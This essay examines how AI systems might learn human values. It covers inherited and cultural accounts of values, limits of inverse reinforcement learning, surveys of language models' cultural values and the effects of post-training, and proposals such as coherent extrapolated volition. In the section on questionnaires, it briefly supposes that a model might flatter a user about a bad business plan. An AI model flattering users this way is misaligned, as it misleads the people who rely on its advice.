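Some AI researchers doubt that inherited motives are the main part of human values. On one speculative account, a value such as honesty is a concept that a person learns mainly through language. A child hears adults praise honest people, gains their approval by telling the truth, and comes to feel good about the idea of honesty itself. Hunger and fear control her behavior when she is starving or in danger. In a comfortable life they leave many choices open, and she makes those choices according to what her culture has taught her she ought to do.

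This would explain why a book or a change of friends can alter someone's values. It would also explain why logically unrelated opinions, such as those about taxes and abortion, often go together. If people hear two ideas mentioned together often enough, their feelings about one may spread to the other. Smart and colleagues similarly recommend treating values as products of particular social settings and draw a parallel with Barrett's theory of emotion.

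If this is right, a mammalian prior is most informative about the values a learner least needs help with. Few designers need a theory of the brain to know that people avoid starvation. Records of what people say to one another would be a better guide to whether they think it is wrong to lie to a dying friend. Twin studies suggest that genes influence how conservative people are, which is evidence against a purely cultural account, but the account here allows for innate differences in which ideas people find attractive. Sarma and Hay could also accept most of it, because they include culture in their division. The remaining disagreement is about how much a learner gains by starting with the mammalian part.

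Others accept that values have an evolutionary origin but deny that evolution has given people a single scale of value. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which people consistently judge some options better than others. He traces them to what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that substitute for natural selection. Bitterness, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that could have poisoned it. Evolution added many such mechanisms, which respond to different things and often conflict. The sound of a cracking twig can make fear override hunger immediately, without any calculation of total value.

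Heylighen argues that value pluralism, or having many values that no one can reduce to a single score, is an advantage and not a defect for a superintelligent AI to remove. Competing concerns restrain one another, but a system that maximises one measure tends to exploit whatever the measure leaves out. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

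He argues in part that maximising utility is computationally impossible in the real world, because there are too many sequences of events to evaluate. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. But chess programs beat the best human players at a single objective without examining every sequence. The number of sequences therefore rules out perfect maximisation, but not a system that pursues one goal very effectively. His argument from the complexity of values is stronger. Someone buying a chair may care about its price, safety, looks, environmental cost and other things she would struggle to name. Even with a complete list, nobody could say whether safety matters to her twice as much as looks or only one and a half times as much.

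A learner that uses pluralism as a prior should expect the weight of a value to change with the situation. It is less clear what pluralism implies for the learner's target. Heylighen gives the example of people who eat without restraint when hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are not. A system could learn both patterns perfectly. But if it orders a man's groceries on Monday, when he has just eaten, it must still decide whether to buy the ice cream he will want on Friday night. Evolution may have favoured people who switch between aims because switching helped them survive, but this does not show which aim a system should serve.

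### Telling values from mistakes

The grocery order also raises a problem that unlimited observation would not solve, because a learner cannot tell from the man's behaviour whether he is acting on his values or failing to. The same is true of the smoker who tells his doctor he wants to stop.

A common model in inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. Let *d* be how much more the man values ice cream than fruit, and *b* how strongly his choices respond to his values. In this model, he chooses ice cream with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*bd*)). If he chooses it on 70% of evenings, *bd* must be about 0.85. Very different combinations give that result:

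| *b* | *d* | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | He clearly prefers ice cream, and his choices follow his values loosely |
| 10 | 0.085 | He barely prefers ice cream, but his choices respond to small differences |
| −1 | −0.85 | He prefers fruit, but craving tends to make him choose against his values |

Watching him for another thousand evenings would give a more precise figure for *bd*, but it would never separate *b* from *d*.

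Armstrong and Mindermann prove a far more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which is the process that turns those wants into actions, biases and mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The same actions could come from a perfectly rational person who wants to act that way, a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex, or a person who wants the opposite and fails every time.

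When several theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be. A realistic account, with ordinary human wants and a long list of biases, is likely to be more complicated. The learner therefore needs some assumption about values or errors that it cannot get from behaviour.

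Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what can go wrong once a learner has adopted a model of how people choose. Even if the model is right, several reward functions typically fit the same behaviour. In practice the model will be wrong, because no simple model captures how human preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far a person can depart from the standard models before the learner draws false conclusions.

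These results mean that evidence may never correct a mistaken prior. More observations would bring the estimate in the obedience example arbitrarily close to 0.2, but in the ice cream example no observation favours one row of the table over another. A learner that starts out treating the first explanation as nine times as probable as the third will still do so after a million evenings. On a question like this, the prior permanently determines what the system takes the man to value, much as a target would.

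Errors in the science behind a prior could therefore last as long as the system does. For example, a designer who had relied on the original result of the cucumber and grape experiment, which came from five monkeys, might have given a system too much confidence that a sense of fairness is older than our species. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) propose a systematic effort to replicate "linchpin" findings about human values, which are results that much other work depends on. They note that legitimate disagreements remain, such as that between Panksepp's and Barrett's views of emotion, and suggest structured debate among experts where replication is not enough.

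Reliable findings about conserved dispositions could supply part of the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing. They could rule out the idea that thirsty people hate water and keep drinking it by mistake. They might also help to estimate *b*. If biology justified assuming that the man values water over continued thirst by 2 units, and he drank on 99% of the occasions when he was thirsty, *b* would be about 2.3. If the same figure applied to desserts, *d* would be about 0.37, so he really would prefer ice cream. But someone who thinks he is giving in to a craving believes that his choices follow his values less well with desserts than with water, and data about thirst cannot show whether that is true.

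Dearnaley hopes that evolutionary psychology can fill this gap with a "theory of errors", which would identify when people are likely to be wrong about what they want, particularly in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. This seems plausible for sugar, since the taste for it once led people to scarce calories and now leads many of them to illness. But the same reasoning would also count adoption as an error, because a couple who spend twenty years raising an unrelated child are using an old disposition, parental care, in a way that does not serve its evolved function. Few people would call their love for the child a mistake. The adoptive parents and the man who overeats differ in whether they endorse what they are doing, and a theory of evolutionary function cannot determine that.

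In a more contentious case, Dearnaley's essay argues that people who give moral weight to AI systems are making a category error, because moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved beings. He thinks acting on this error could put humanity at risk. One commenter answered that the suffering of any sentient being matters, even if this concern is an error in evolutionary terms. The two could agree about how moral concern evolved and still disagree about whether a value learner should preserve or correct people's concern for AI systems.

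## Evidence from language models trained on human text

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, which produces a base model. They then turn it into an assistant by post-training it on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Both stages pool values that vary from person to person. Language models therefore provide an unplanned test of what a value learner ends up with when its evidence comes from many people.

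Australians approve of divorce far more than Pakistanis do. A model trained on writing from both countries might learn only the views on marriage that both groups share, or it might give the Australian answer. Its answers might also vary from one occasion to the next, as answers vary from person to person.

### Whose answers models resemble

In 2026 The Economist asked 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey and placed the models on a map that researchers use for countries. One axis runs from traditional, religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic security to personal freedom. Most models fell in the same secular, freedom-minded quarter as the Western democracies, and generally further from the center than those countries, according to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the article at length.

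The distance between models and countries is less surprising than its direction, because a country's position averages the answers of people who disagree, while a model usually gives one answer. If 60% of a country's people chose the secular answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions, the country would score 0.6, but a model that always gave the most common answer would score 1.

A developer's nationality predicts little about where its model falls on the map. The investor Tunguz (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were close together, while R1 and a later model from the same company were at opposite ends of the secular axis.

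*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten American and ten Chinese models with thousands of people from the two countries. It used the revised moral foundations questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey items about whether actions such as divorce and casual sex are justifiable. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The measure of similarity works like a correlation, and on the survey items it was about 0.30 higher for American than for Chinese participants. A model's country of origin changed this difference by only 0.03. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the difference slightly.

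Care separated the Chinese participants from the models more than any other moral concern. Americans and models rated statements about care above all others, whereas Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Removing those statements closed about a third of the gap between the Chinese participants and the models. Chinese participants presumably share the old mammalian disposition to nurture, so a model's high score for care seems to reflect how Americans answer questionnaires rather than that disposition. Haslett and colleagues suggest that developers reinforce the pattern when they train models to be harmless.

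Earlier models also resembled Western populations. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) found that the models' performance on psychological tasks was most like that of people in WEIRD societies. The further a population was from those societies, the less the models resembled it, with a correlation of −0.70. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the values of five GPT models were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought later versions closer to that country's values in 71–81% of cases.

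Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four newer models on 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries, including Egypt and Mexico. They measured the gap between a model's answer and the distribution of people's answers on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible mismatch).

| Model | Ordinary answer in English | Answering as someone from the country | Predicting how someone from the country would answer |
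|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Part of every gap comes from disagreement among people. If half of a country chose each end of a scale, any single answer would have a gap of 0.5. The drop from one column to the next is easier to interpret, because the people being compared with the model stay the same. Three of the four models came closest when they had to predict, so they contain information about other populations that their ordinary answers don't show. The improvement was largest for religion. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 overestimated it in India and underestimated it in China.

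A value learner could use such predictions as a prior. The model's ordinary answers are closer to a target, because they influence the advice it gives when nobody has mentioned a country.

### What preference training does to the spread

In a 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, Sorensen and colleagues wrote that a model might serve people who disagree by presenting the range of reasonable answers, adopting the outlook of a group the user specifies, or giving each answer about as often as people do. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites their work as finding that base models reflect values across countries better than post-trained models do. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) summarises other early studies in which training on human preferences concentrated a model's survey answers on a few options.

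*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why this can happen. The standard method gives each answer a score and assumes, as in the ice cream example, that a rater usually but not always picks the answer with the higher score. It then trains the model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. If a share *p* of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best policy under this method gives A rather than B with odds of

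starting odds × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

Typical settings raise people's preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power. For a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the results are:

| Raters who prefer A | How often the model gives A (10th power) | How often the model gives A (100th power) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

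If 60 people sincerely prefer answer A and 40 sincerely prefer answer B, the method treats the preferences of the 40 as mistakes. This would make sense if all the ratings came from one person whose choices were slightly random. A 60–40 split would then mean that A was a little better, and a good assistant should nearly always give it.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, looked for this loss of variety in more recent models. They had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 questions about economics as if they were Americans in an interview, then compared the spread of answers with that in a 2019 survey. All three base models came closer to the human spread than their post-trained versions did. For the largest, Olmo 3 32B, 27% of the answers would have had to change to match the survey, compared with 43% for its post-trained version.

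The base model's answers were wrong by 27%, the same error as dividing the answers equally among the four options, so it hardly reproduced public opinion. It did better than an equal split on a measure that penalises distant answers more than near misses. When the researchers asked the models to imitate groups such as Democrats or Protestants, base models showed about 70% of the true differences between groups, and post-trained models roughly doubled them.

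Post-trained models were generally better at estimating the percentages directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong by only 14%. Post-training can therefore improve a model's description of human variety while making its own answers less varied. The study covered only American opinion, and developers do not release the base versions of their strongest models, so the gap could be different in other countries or for those models.

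In a more controlled experiment, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three base models on datasets in which one group supplied anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers. On questions that the training covered, the models became more one-sided than the data, whichever sequence of training methods the researchers used. The pattern remained when they measured the full distribution of each model's answers instead of counting only its most likely answer. Having the models reason before answering brought the balance close to that of the data.

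How easily more training can undo a preference depends on the method. Training on a roughly balanced set of example answers made the models neutral again, while training on a balanced set of comparisons between answers left them close to where they had started. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly reports that the example-answer stage generally establishes a model's values and that later preference training rarely realigns them. The formula shows how this can happen. If the model initially gives B a hundred times as often as A, and 60% of raters prefer A, multiplying the initial odds by the 10th power of 60/40 raises the odds of A to only about 58 to 100, so the model would still usually give the minority's answer.

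Preferences can also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the output of models that had learned one group's opinions, and the smaller models picked up those preferences even though the output contained no explicit opinion questions. This supports one of Haslett and colleagues' possible explanations for why Chinese models resemble Americans: some companies may have trained their models on the output of American ones.

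### Schwartz's circle in a machine

A model could organise values as people do but rank them differently. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) searched a model's internal activity for patterns corresponding to each of Schwartz's ten values. It compared the patterns for values the model expressed by default with those for values it was instructed to hold, and analysed what they had in common. In a two-dimensional plot that captured 72.5% of the variance, the ten values formed an arrangement close to Schwartz's circle.

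Among people, however, the circle of ten values comes from differences between individuals, so the closest equivalent for language models is a comparison of many models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) identified five dimensions on which models differ. One of them, risk-taking, correlated 0.58 with stimulation and 0.60 with self-direction, but −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity. These correlations reproduce one of the main oppositions in the circle. Another dimension, rationality, did not correlate above 0.5 with any of the ten values.

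The circle is weaker evidence of conserved motives because training on text is enough to produce much of the same structure in a language model, which has no childhood and never has to choose between surfing and a steady job. The text might carry that structure because of what the words mean or because the people who wrote it faced those choices, and results from the models don't distinguish between these explanations.

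Language models' ranking of values only partly matches the human one. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that models' answers tend to favour benevolence and universalism and to reject power, much as those of Schwartz and Bardi's respondents did. But they also favour conformity and security, while people in most countries rank self-direction above both. The preference for conformity seems at odds with The Economist's map, which places models at the freedom-minded end. Different models and questions may explain this, but so may Schwartz's definition of conformity, which includes not upsetting others. Developers want that trait in an assistant, and it is compatible with approving of other people's divorces.

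### Changing the question

If a model held values as people do, its answers should stay the same when a question is reworded. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite several studies in which models' answers changed with the order or labels of the options. Partly for this reason, they asked models for free-text answers and had another model sort them into categories.

Changing the language has a large effect too. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey items to four models in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and found that the answers clustered by language more than by model. Answers can change a lot without moving towards those of people who speak the language, which may explain the apparent conflict with Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese prompts made little difference. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study,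 changing only the language moved answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but the gap between the models' answers and those of the language's speakers hardly changed for Claude and GPT, shrank slightly for Gemini and grew for Qwen.

When the prompt also included the user's country, the total shift from the models' English answers rose to between 0.15 and 0.17. A person might also soften an opinion to be polite to a foreign guest, but we would not usually conclude that her values had changed.

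Training can make some answers stable. Liu and colleagues trained their models on reworded survey questions, and the preferences carried over to the original wording. Neutral models were easier to sway. One intervention, which the researchers call an override, flipped 58% of answers in models that had been neutral throughout training, but only 2% in models that had favoured Republican answers throughout. So a model may score as balanced because small changes in the prompt decide its answers, rather than because it has a settled moderate view.

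Questionnaires are also weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. According to the review of model psychometrics, values measured by questionnaire often differ from those a model shows in open-ended conversation. A model that rates honesty highly on a questionnaire might still flatter a user who asks about a bad business plan, and detecting this would require testing the model with business plans.

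### Who wrote the text

Even a model that perfectly absorbed its training text would not have learned humanity's values, because the text isn't a representative sample of people. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the web is in English. Someone who posts opinions every day contributes far more than a Himba herder who has never published anything. Governments also influence the text. The Economist's article describes research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its language were to its government, compared with the answers in English.

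Even if the text represented everyone equally, a model's agreement with most people would not show that it had learned a conserved disposition. Suppose a model says, as nearly everyone would, that parents should look after their children. It could have learned this from bedtime stories, family law and complaints about absent fathers. The same text could exist whether its writers had inherited their concern for children genetically or learned it from their own parents. The model's agreement therefore adds nothing to the evidence from animals and infants about where that concern comes from.

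Comparing models trained on different text could help separate values that vary from values that do not. The Economist tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. It rated God as extremely important and described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Less than a century is too short for evolution to explain why Talkie differs from more secular models. Values that the old and new models share would be better candidates for conserved dispositions, but they may also come from shared culture, since writers in 1930 and 2026 have the Bible, Shakespeare and much of their law in common.

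## Whether typical values are the right ones to aim at

Suppose researchers overcame all these difficulties and produced an accurate list of the values that most people share by descent. A developer who wanted an AI system to promote them would still need a reason to do so. The simplest argument goes:

1. Most humans are disposed to value X, and biological inheritance has conserved the disposition.
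2. So an AI system should promote X.

A description of what most humans are disposed by descent to value doesn't by itself establish what AI systems should promote. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. The argument needs another premise, such as "AI systems should promote whatever most humans are disposed by descent to value".

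G. E. Moore's open question argument, from 1903, is an objection to attempts to make that premise true by defining "good" as "what most humans are disposed to value". Someone who knows that most humans value revenge can still sensibly ask whether revenge is good, which would be a silly question if the two phrases meant the same thing.

Hume and Moore show that somebody has to defend the missing premise, not that it is false. Facts about human nature can still be relevant to decisions. Ramsey, for example, thinks they can inform debates about human enhancement. If a drug that improved concentration also weakened people's attachment to their children, that would be a good reason to refuse it, but only for someone who already thought the attachment worth keeping.

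### What the target would include and leave out

Machery does not claim that typical values are the right ones to aim at. He writes that there is nothing wrong with lacking the traits that belong to human nature, and he accepts that his concept of human nature doesn't determine what a normal human looks like. His examples of these traits include bias against outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume's description of human nature also included prejudice and selfishness.

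Most people might prefer that a hospital treat a local patient before an equally sick migrant. If so, an AI system that allocated scarce appointments according to typical values would move the migrant down the queue. Better psychological research would not correct this, because the system's description of people's values would already be accurate.

Many people who have the bias are ashamed of it, so a defender of the proposal could leave it off a list of values. The same reasoning would exclude other prejudices people disown, but not the forms of partiality they openly endorse, such as giving jobs to fellow citizens first.

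The target would also omit moral views that are recent or that few people hold. Machery observes that people in most cultures and periods have emphasised the differences between human groups more than what humans have in common. In the decades around 1900, European and American scientists were still inventing racial classifications. It is therefore doubtful that concern for all humanity is a typical value, and even more doubtful that it is a conserved one.

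Americans' inherited dispositions can hardly have changed between 1800 and 2000. A list of them would have been nearly the same in both years, so it could not show that the later generation was right to reject slavery.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that people can extend their evolved moral sense from their tribe to all humanity, and even to other animals. They can also narrow it, as when wartime propaganda persuades people that their neighbours are vermin. Both changes use the same inherited capacity, so anyone who prefers extending it needs a reason beyond the capacity itself.

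### Natural goodness

Aristotelian naturalists think that some descriptions of living things do set standards. An eye that cannot focus is defective, because eyes are for seeing. Aristotle argued that humans also have a characteristic function, which is to live by reason, and that a good human does this well. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that moral judgements about people are the same sort of evaluation as judgements about plants and animals. On her view, a person without kindness or honesty has a defect in much the way an oak with shallow roots does.

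In evolutionary biology, there is no final form that members of a species are meant to reach. Michael Thompson, another of these naturalists, replies that the relevant idea of a life form doesn't come from evolutionary biology. He points to statements such as "the domestic cat has four legs", which remain true however many cats lose a leg. Such statements can even describe something rare. Very few green turtle hatchlings live long enough to breed, but a description of how the green turtle lives would have to include breeding.

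This gives the naturalists a good answer about outgroup bias, because a trait can be common and still be a defect. If every dog in a town had mange, mange would not become part of being a healthy dog. But the same answer prevents them from supporting a target based on frequency, so they need some other way to find out what the human life form requires.

In Rosalind Hursthouse's account, traits are good in a social animal if they serve four ends: its survival, the continuance of its species, its characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and the proper functioning of its group. Humans, who can reason, flourish when they do what they correctly think they have reason to do, provided they still serve these ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that impersonal benevolence, or equal concern for everyone, is unlikely to be a virtue under this constraint. A moderate bias against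 outsiders might meet it better, since it could help a group function.

Martha Nussbaum avoids such results by using ethical judgements to decide what belongs to human nature. Because those judgements already determine what is valuable, it is hard to see what the concept of human nature adds.

James Lenman raises the more basic objection that evaluations of plants and animals lack the authority of moral ones. A tapeworm that thrives in someone's gut is an excellent example of its species, but nobody has a reason to help it. A woman who doesn't want children could accept that she isn't helping her species continue and ask why that should matter to her. The naturalists would say that humans are different because they can reason. If so, she may have to consult her reasons rather than the habits of her species.

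### Serving people as they are

An engineer might reply that an AI developer's job is to build something useful to people as they are, prejudices included, not to discover what is truly good. A lawyer doesn't try to improve a client's character before drafting her will. A developer who replaced ordinary values with supposedly better ones would be trusting his own judgement over that of billions of people, few of whom would have agreed to it.

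That is a strong argument against moral reform by software companies. It also gives a system a reason to know about outgroup bias, but only as part of its prior, for example to predict how a town might react to a new refugee centre.

The reply also depends on an attractive moral premise of its own, that AI systems should help people get what they want. But that premise supports aiming at the values of the particular person the system serves, however unusual, rather than typical values. It also doesn't protect third parties. If a landlord asks a system to screen out tenants of another ethnicity, helping him would harm the applicants. The developer has to decide whose wishes count, and outgroup bias is a poor guide to that decision.

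### Coherent extrapolated volition

The cluster could instead be a starting point from which people select values by reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. Like Dearnaley's alternative, this proposal starts from human psychology as it is.

The system first works out what people would want if they knew more. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in the relevant sense he wants box B. The system also works out what people would want if they thought faster, and if they were more like the people they wish they were. In another example, Fred intends to kill Steve. He believes he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow and thinks is never a good reason to kill.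 Without the hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the system does not treat the killing as part of what he wants.

Finally, the system models how people would influence one another as they matured, and looks for where their wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also suggests requiring more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to prevent one, though he says in the same essay that he was still revising these rules.

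He distinguishes "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were. Outgroup bias would count as human, but it would drop out of the result if enough people, once better informed and less afraid, wished they didn't have it.

The proposal relies heavily on a shared psychology. Yudkowsky thinks people have hundreds of drives and don't notice how much they take for granted when they make moral statements. An instruction such as "protect people from harm" makes sense to listeners who also care about liberty, but a machine that followed it literally might lock everyone up. A list of ten principles would leave out everything else people care about. He therefore wants the system to learn from human minds directly.

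He also relies on most people wanting to be better. He writes that this wish "looks culturally universal", but he calls his evidence worthless and considers the possibility that only 20% of people care about being nice. The other 80% might then approve a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He thinks programmers should not adjust the process to exclude this result, because they would then be imposing their own values. At most, they could switch the system off or appoint a "Last Judge" to review the outcome and approve or reject it.

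Yudkowsky notes that the interracial marriages of 2000 would have disgusted even most abolitionists of 1800. A judge who was horrified by the outcome would likewise find it difficult to tell whether it was a disaster or whether they were reacting as those abolitionists would have.

### What the filter relies on

Compassion and hatred may both be common and old, so if reflection keeps compassion and discards hatred, then reflection, rather than frequency or ancestry, determines which dispositions to aim at. Yudkowsky has a good reply, which is that the judgement that compassion is better than hatred also comes from a human brain. Reflection is then part of human psychology, and nobody has to bring in a standard from outside.

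Whether people share the filter is therefore crucial. Suppose two sisters are deciding whether to send money to a cousin who gambles or to a famine charity abroad. One tests her decision by asking what an impartial stranger would advise, and the other by asking what their grandmother would have been proud of. More facts about famine and gambling might not lead them to agree. Asking each sister which test is wiser might not help either, since she might use her own test to answer.

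Yudkowsky says that defining wisdom as whatever a wiser person would call wisdom is circular. He says one can instead ask how people would define it if they knew more and thought faster, then repeat the process with the new definition until it stops changing. This avoids the circularity, but people who start with different definitions could still end up with different ones. He accepts that the programmers' choices could have a similar effect, since different reasonable starting rules might lead to different stable results.

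More knowledge can also create wishes instead of revealing them. The forum essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical simulation will end. The hunter-gatherer could acquire the computer scientist's wish after years of education, but he might have acquired a different one with a different teacher. Yudkowsky similarly says that if Fred, an imagined hunter-gatherer from remote islands, learned enough to design an AI system, different possible versions of him would probably design different ones.

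A later explanation of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, accepts that people probably don't all share exactly the same moral questions. The system should not intervene where their extrapolated wishes conflict. It might prevent human extinction, which nearly everyone opposes, but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

Leaving matters alone is sensible for pizza, but it isn't neutral when an existing practice harms someone. If a country excludes refugees and people's extrapolated wishes disagree about whether it should, inaction favours those who want to keep the refugees out. The system is likely to leave alone some of the disputes that made a definition of human values seem useful.

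### Evolution and moral truth

The filter might discard too little because evolution shaped the reflecting mind as well as the dispositions it examines. Street (2006) uses a similar worry in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* to argue against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, so realists must explain how that influence relates to independent truths about value.

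Realists about value might say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to what is truly good. In that case, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values were correct. Or they might say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect what was truly good. Street thinks this is bad science because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not such care was good in itself.

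Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the second answer. He argues that the three main objections to such a "tracking" relation between moral attitudes and moral facts fail, and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma.

Even if he is right, the proposal about human values gains little. Selection may have favoured both care for children and bias against outsiders. A realist who thinks only the first tracks a moral truth needs some way to tell them apart other than their frequency and ancestry.

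If Street is right that value depends on what people care about, the proposal initially looks stronger, because there is no independent truth that a list of typical values could get wrong. But value could depend on what each person cares about rather than on what is typical of the species. A man who has never wanted revenge would not gain a reason to seek it by learning that most people want it.

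An evolutionary origin doesn't discredit a value either. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Evolution explains why they care, but people who do care would refuse the pill, even for a reward. Many people would gladly take a different pill that removed their bias against outsiders, though that bias may be just as natural. In both cases, they would be judging the disposition by what they care about, not by its origin.

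### Who loses, and what people could agree to

Any majority threshold leaves some people out. This is harmless while the list only describes humans, but it can hurt people once a machine acts on it. For example, a care robot that aimed at typical values might keep inviting neighbours to visit an old man who has always preferred to be alone.

The stakes are higher if typical traits also determine who has rights. Hull, quoted by Machery, suggested that philosophers should stop trying to show that all humans are essentially the same and instead explain "why we must all be essentially the same" to have human rights. If rights depended on having typical dispositions, someone born without them would lose protection, perhaps when she needed it most. The list of typical dispositions is irrelevant to rights if they depend instead on being able to suffer or on having human parents.

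Nussbaum's theory is an example of how difficult it is to use a norm for the species, even with good intentions. She wants governments to help people reach a threshold of human capacities, partly to benefit disabled people. Critics call this illiberal because it denies groups such as deaf communities the right to set the standards for their own way of life.

Yudkowsky considers a similar complaint about his own proposal, that it would put inalienable rights to a vote. He replies that an AI system can learn about such rights only from people, and that if he wrote down ten himself, at least three would be wrong. He expects extrapolated humanity to adopt a bill of rights. His modesty is admirable, but a minority would suffer for it if the vote went against them.

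The philosopher Iason Gabriel recommends a different aim in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, not to identify the true morality. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require moral philosophers to agree first. As Sekatskaya observes, even the experts don't all accept the same list of values.

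John Rawls proposed testing whether rules are fair by asking which ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. If two villages were quarrelling over a river, for example, villagers who didn't know whether they lived upstream or downstream would have good reason to reject a rule that let the upstream village take most of the water. They could agree on how to share the water and still be just as loyal to their own village.

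Arbital makes a related case for agreeing on a procedure. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to settle the question by experiment. The comparison is only partly convincing, because scientists largely agree about what counts as evidence, whereas people disagree about what counts as fair.

The outcome also depends on the terms of the negotiation. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one scheme, under which a lottery would make one participant dictator if talks failed. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% value a wonderful future at 1, nothing at all at 0 and hell at −100. For the 99%, failed talks would be worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01, which is worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1% control of all resources in return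 for a promise not to harm them. A rule that threats don't count would prevent this, but it is a moral judgement about fairness that the participants would have to accept before they began.

So fair agreement also needs a moral premise, roughly that the people who must live with a decision should be able to accept it. The old man who likes to be alone could object to a rule that made visits compulsory, even if wanting company is typical. Infants and nonhuman animals cannot object, so someone would have to decide who speaks for them. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the extrapolated wishes of people alive today would determine whether chimpanzees get a say.

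Evidence about conserved dispositions could still help the negotiators predict which agreements people will keep. Parents might agree to a rule requiring them to treat a stranger's child exactly like their own, but very few would follow it in a famine.
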